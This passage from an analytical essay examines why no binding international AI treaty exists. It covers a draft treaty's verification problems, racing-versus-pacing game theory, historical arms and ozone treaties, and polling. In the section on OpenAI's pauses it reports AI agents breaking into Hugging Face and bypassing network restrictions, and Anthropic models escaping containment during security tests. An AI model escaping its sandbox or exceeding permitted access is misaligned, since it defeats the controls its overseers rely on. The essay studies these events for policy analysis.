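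A treaty signed today would therefore depend on people visiting buildings and reading records. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That standard is much easier to meet, but it works only if other governments respond to the evidence.

The draft treaty also relies on an outdated assumption. Scher and colleagues explain that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They thought this was acceptable because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. AI now leads a substantial share of Anthropic's research, so inspectors would also need to know whether the models in a permitted data centre were answering customers' questions or designing better training methods. Scher and colleagues say this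 would require more invasive monitoring.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

A government could use many of the draft treaty's powers, such as tracking researchers, controlling chips and deciding which experiments are legal, against critics or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the alternative is worse, because a successful race could leave superintelligence under the control of "perhaps 1-10 individuals". They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, the treaty would create new powers over research to prevent a concentration of power that was not going to happen.

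The drafters also concede that their treaty would give up useful AI. They reply that people could keep running today's models and building specialised ones, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the loss. Whether it would depends greatly on the length of the halt. If a catastrophe would destroy 100 years of AI's benefits, a ten-year halt that lost all the benefits would have to remove the entire 10% risk to make up for them. If access to existing models preserved four fifths of the benefits, a reduction of two percentage points would be enough. The drafters' case therefore relies heavily on the exceptions for existing and specialised models.

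Countries that came late to AI could fairly complain that the draft would keep them behind. American and Chinese companies would keep models that nobody else could legally match, and the two governments could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. The drafters offer these countries security, access to chips for permitted uses and possible seats on the council. Published weights would also let them run some models larger than they could train. But only the council could let a member buy chipmaking equipment, so the United States or China could prevent a poorer country from building its own industry. Americans have the opposite complaint, that the treaty would cede their country's lead, which the drafters admit.

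Finally, the treaty might give governments a false sense of security, because a cautious country could stop its own research while a rival continued in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the treaty. They combine several detection methods, so that a project hidden from satellites might still be discovered through sales records or an employee.

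A country could also break the treaty openly. Because the draft lets members keep their chips, a government that seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours and reach 10^26 in about 12 days. The drafters considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries years to respond, but decided against it because too much useful AI would be lost. The treaty therefore depends on governments being able to detect a violation and agree on a response within days.

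## Why the statements have not produced a binding agreement

There may be no treaty because each country gains by racing, because no one could verify compliance, because governments disagree about the danger, or because voters haven't demanded one. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If two governments want a limit but don't trust each other, inspections could help them more than another open letter would. Inspections won't help if a government doesn't want a limit.

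### A race between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to pace their AI development or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or pace their AI scaling. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A declaration can't solve it, because A would do better by racing even if it fully believed B's promise to pace.

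Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because a country that races might lose control of its own AI. A then does better to pace if B paces but should still race if B races, so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. As in the earlier example of the two AI companies, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. A should pace if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pace.

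Declarations can help in this second game by raising each country's confidence in the other, but they are weaker evidence of a country's intentions than they look. A country that secretly planned to race would get 2 if its rival paced and only 1 if its rival raced, so it would also want to promise to pace. Steps that a secret racer would want to avoid, such as letting inspectors in, are more convincing.

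A country that is ahead may also prefer to race. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way". Suppose the leader expects to win, so that a joint race is worth 3.5 to it and mutual pacing is still worth 3. It would then refuse to pace even if inspectors caught every violation, because getting caught would only start the race it wanted. Trump's public remarks fit this game better than the prisoner's dilemma, because a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would want a verified agreement to pace, and Trump has shown no interest in one.

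### How good inspections would need to be

In the first game, suppose that a country caught cheating on an agreement ends up in a mutual race. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Honest pacing is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice when *d* is above one third.

This is encouraging, because inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions:

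| Change to the assumptions | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| An honest country has a 10% chance of a false accusation, which also starts a race | 40% |
| The other country responds to only half of the violations it detects | 67% |
| Racing alone is worth 10 | 78% |

A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance needs much better inspections than one that sees it as another useful technology. A declaration can define violations and set out how the signatories would respond, but it gives them no way to find a hidden data centre.

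Verification is an obstacle to a strict treaty because the best hardware methods are years away. But it probably doesn't explain why no such treaty exists yet, since the published results of talks between the United States and China give no sign that the two countries discussed inspecting training runs.

Governments have also accepted intrusive inspections when they were frightened enough. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Finke argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Few leaders talk about AI in those terms, so verification may be weak partly because leaders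 are not very worried.

### One sceptical government is enough

Disagreement about the risk matters because a government's view of the risk determines whether it values racing alone at 4 or 2. Suppose A values it at 4 and B values it at 2. A will race whatever B does. B would have paced with a partner that shared its view, but if it knows A's view it will race too, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if it paces alone.

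Almost every government can therefore be concerned and still not agree on a limit, as long as one of the two that matter most is as unconvinced as Trump's. Researchers also disagree, so a sceptical president can find a distinguished expert who shares his view.

Disagreement only partly explains the lack of a binding agreement. The 20 countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control share considerable alarm. Although they have few frontier developers, they could have negotiated a treaty setting common conditions for selling frontier models in their markets.

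### What OpenAI's pauses showed

OpenAI is an example of one competitor slowing down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At that point, its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

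OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used. Evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks gave the company another reason to go slowly.

The second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, an agent assigned to retrieve information bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest generation of models but kept ChatGPT running. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

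OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September, five days after the incident. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not confirm until 23 October that training had resumed, three weeks after it restarted. The delay was harmless for a voluntary pause, but under a treaty, a rival government that relied on company announcements would have believed for those three weeks that training was still paused.

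There is little sign that rivals followed OpenAI. Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. Anthropic was responding to three escapes by its own models during outside security tests, so these steps look more like an attempt to fix its own problems than a response to OpenAI.

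OpenAI seems to have stayed at the frontier despite the pauses. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. By the end of November, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

So pacing alone isn't always worth 0. A company can stop for a week or two, fix a specific problem and carry on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes some lasting gains: frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But pausing to repair a sandbox is a much smaller commitment than slowing down until researchers understand how to control the next generation of models. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right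 to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would.

Such a company would also want rules that bind its competitors. OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety requirements and compatible international approaches to managing risk. This position fits the incentive explanation well, though a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose the details of every bill.

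### Three treaties that did come into force

The 2023 pause letter is less than four years old, and earlier treaties on dangerous technologies took longer than that.

| Treaty | Early alarm or action | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1954, fallout from an American test sickens Japanese fishermen | 1963 | 9 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925, the Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons | 1975 | 50 |
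| Montreal Protocol | 1974, chemists warn that CFCs could destroy ozone | 1989 | 15 |

The starting dates are debatable. Counting from 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons, the second treaty took only about five years. But the lack of an AI treaty by December 2026 is weak evidence that there will never be one.

#### Nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear testing also had an open letter. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Parents worried that radioactive strontium from the tests was getting into milk and their children's teeth.

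The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Talks on a complete ban then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory, with the United States wanting seven a year and the Soviet Union offering three.

Negotiators avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. The Cuban missile crisis, less than a year earlier, had also frightened both leaders. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The superpowers went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted before the treaty, and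 France and China did not join.

A ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is a poor model for an AI agreement, because a training run releases nothing that a foreign instrument can pick up. An agreement could start with what governments can already detect, such as very large data centres, but better algorithms keep shrinking the data centre that a given capability requires. AI developers also have customers waiting for the results, a commercial pressure that did not exist for atmospheric tests.

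#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments could accept this partly because they didn't much want the weapons. American officials doubted the weapons' military value, especially for a country with nuclear weapons, so Nixon gave them up before there was a treaty. In the game's terms, the United States saw very little value in racing alone.

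The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention let other countries complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Russian government admitted to the programme in 1992.

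This is the best precedent for a quick AI treaty without verification, and it is discouraging. AI is also a harder case because governments and companies badly want frontier models. A country that renounced them would give up medicines and economic growth as well as weapons.

#### The ozone layer

The incentives behind the Montreal Protocol favoured restraint. Pearce and colleagues doubt that scientific agreement did much to produce the protocol, but US Environmental Protection Agency estimates implied that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the country even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and was developing substitutes.

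The negotiators also gave other countries reasons to join. Staying out became expensive because members restricted trade in the chemicals with nonmembers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it.

A treaty on frontier AI could include similar incentives, such as chips and access to existing models for countries that joined. But a refrigerator works just as well with a different coolant, while nobody sells a safe substitute for a more capable general-purpose AI. Scientists could also measure the ozone hole, whereas the worst AI risks are still forecasts.

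### What the public wants

Voters are not indifferent. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. The Future of Life Institute, the British campaign group ControlAI, the Pew Research Center, and the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG have also published polls, but they asked quite different questions:

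| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, United States, September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | When should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Should the law forbid developing AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
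| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Median of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Does AI need regulation? | 70% yes |

The strongest support for limits comes from campaigner-funded polls in the United States and Britain. The broadest surveys asked about AI in general, so many people may have been thinking of privacy or fake videos. Finke notes that data on limiting AI development is sparse in most countries. Pew's survey left out China, where attitudes to AI are much more positive. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

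American opinion undercuts one of Trump's arguments. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. However, respondents rated each priority separately and did not have to choose between them. A poll asking whether the United States should slow down even if China didn't might get a very different answer.

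### Why it has moved governments so little

Neither American party has much to gain from AI as an issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) say AI development is too fast, so concern about it gives voters little reason to switch parties. People under 30 are more worried than people over 60, who are much more likely to vote.

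"Too fast" also isn't a demand that a politician can meet or refuse. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job. Money for job retraining might satisfy him without restricting any AI training runs. Data centres have become a prominent issue in major political races, perhaps because voters can see them and ask candidates to block them. The campaign against nuclear tests had a similar advantage because it linked the contamination of children's milk to a ban that would stop it.

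Organised interests usually care more about regulation than the average voter does. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer, and possibly to use their own systems to influence public opinion. OpenAI's support for mandatory rules is some evidence against that prediction, but it isn't support for a treaty that would cap the company's training.

Public pressure may have contributed to Trump's softer tone before the November midterm elections, when he said he didn't mind guardrails, but changing his tone required little of him. Even a president who fully shared the public's concern would need an agreement with Beijing, where American voters have no influence.

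### The closing window

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they decide to. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, also at the institute, could become unworkable, including chip smuggling, training spread across many small sites, public dependence on AI and a war between the United States and China.

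Barnett judges five of the 15 problems almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The reversible ones include company influence, refusal to accept inspections and a lack of enforcement, which declarations and public pressure might help with. The nearly irreversible ones are technical. Researchers can't forget an efficient algorithm, and nobody can verify that a company has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

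The timetable is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress divides the computing power needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 each year. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the requirement would fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in a little over four years at the slow rate, but in about 14 months at the fast one.

Barnett wants governments to act early because there may be no warning before the point of no return. They would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and perhaps station inspectors at those companies. The United States and China would also tell each other where their large data centres are, but none of these measures would stop a training run.

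Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, and the argument relies on Barnett's claim that no existing model meets this definition. But the models that already lead a substantial share of Anthropic's research might meet it, in which case part of the window has closed.

There is also a reasonable case against hurrying. If the lack of a warning is a reason to act now, the same argument would have applied in 2023 and will apply in 2030, whatever the evidence. A later treaty may also be easier to reach, since on-chip meters could make it much easier to verify and incidents like the one at Hugging Face could persuade governments that are now sceptical. Preparations also have drawbacks. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer them towards cloud services, which would give a few large companies even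 more control over who can use AI.

Haste can also leave a treaty with lasting gaps. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without providing for inspections. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. The case for speed is therefore strongest for measures that governments could easily undo, such as chip registers and incident reports, and weakest for permanent restrictions on research.
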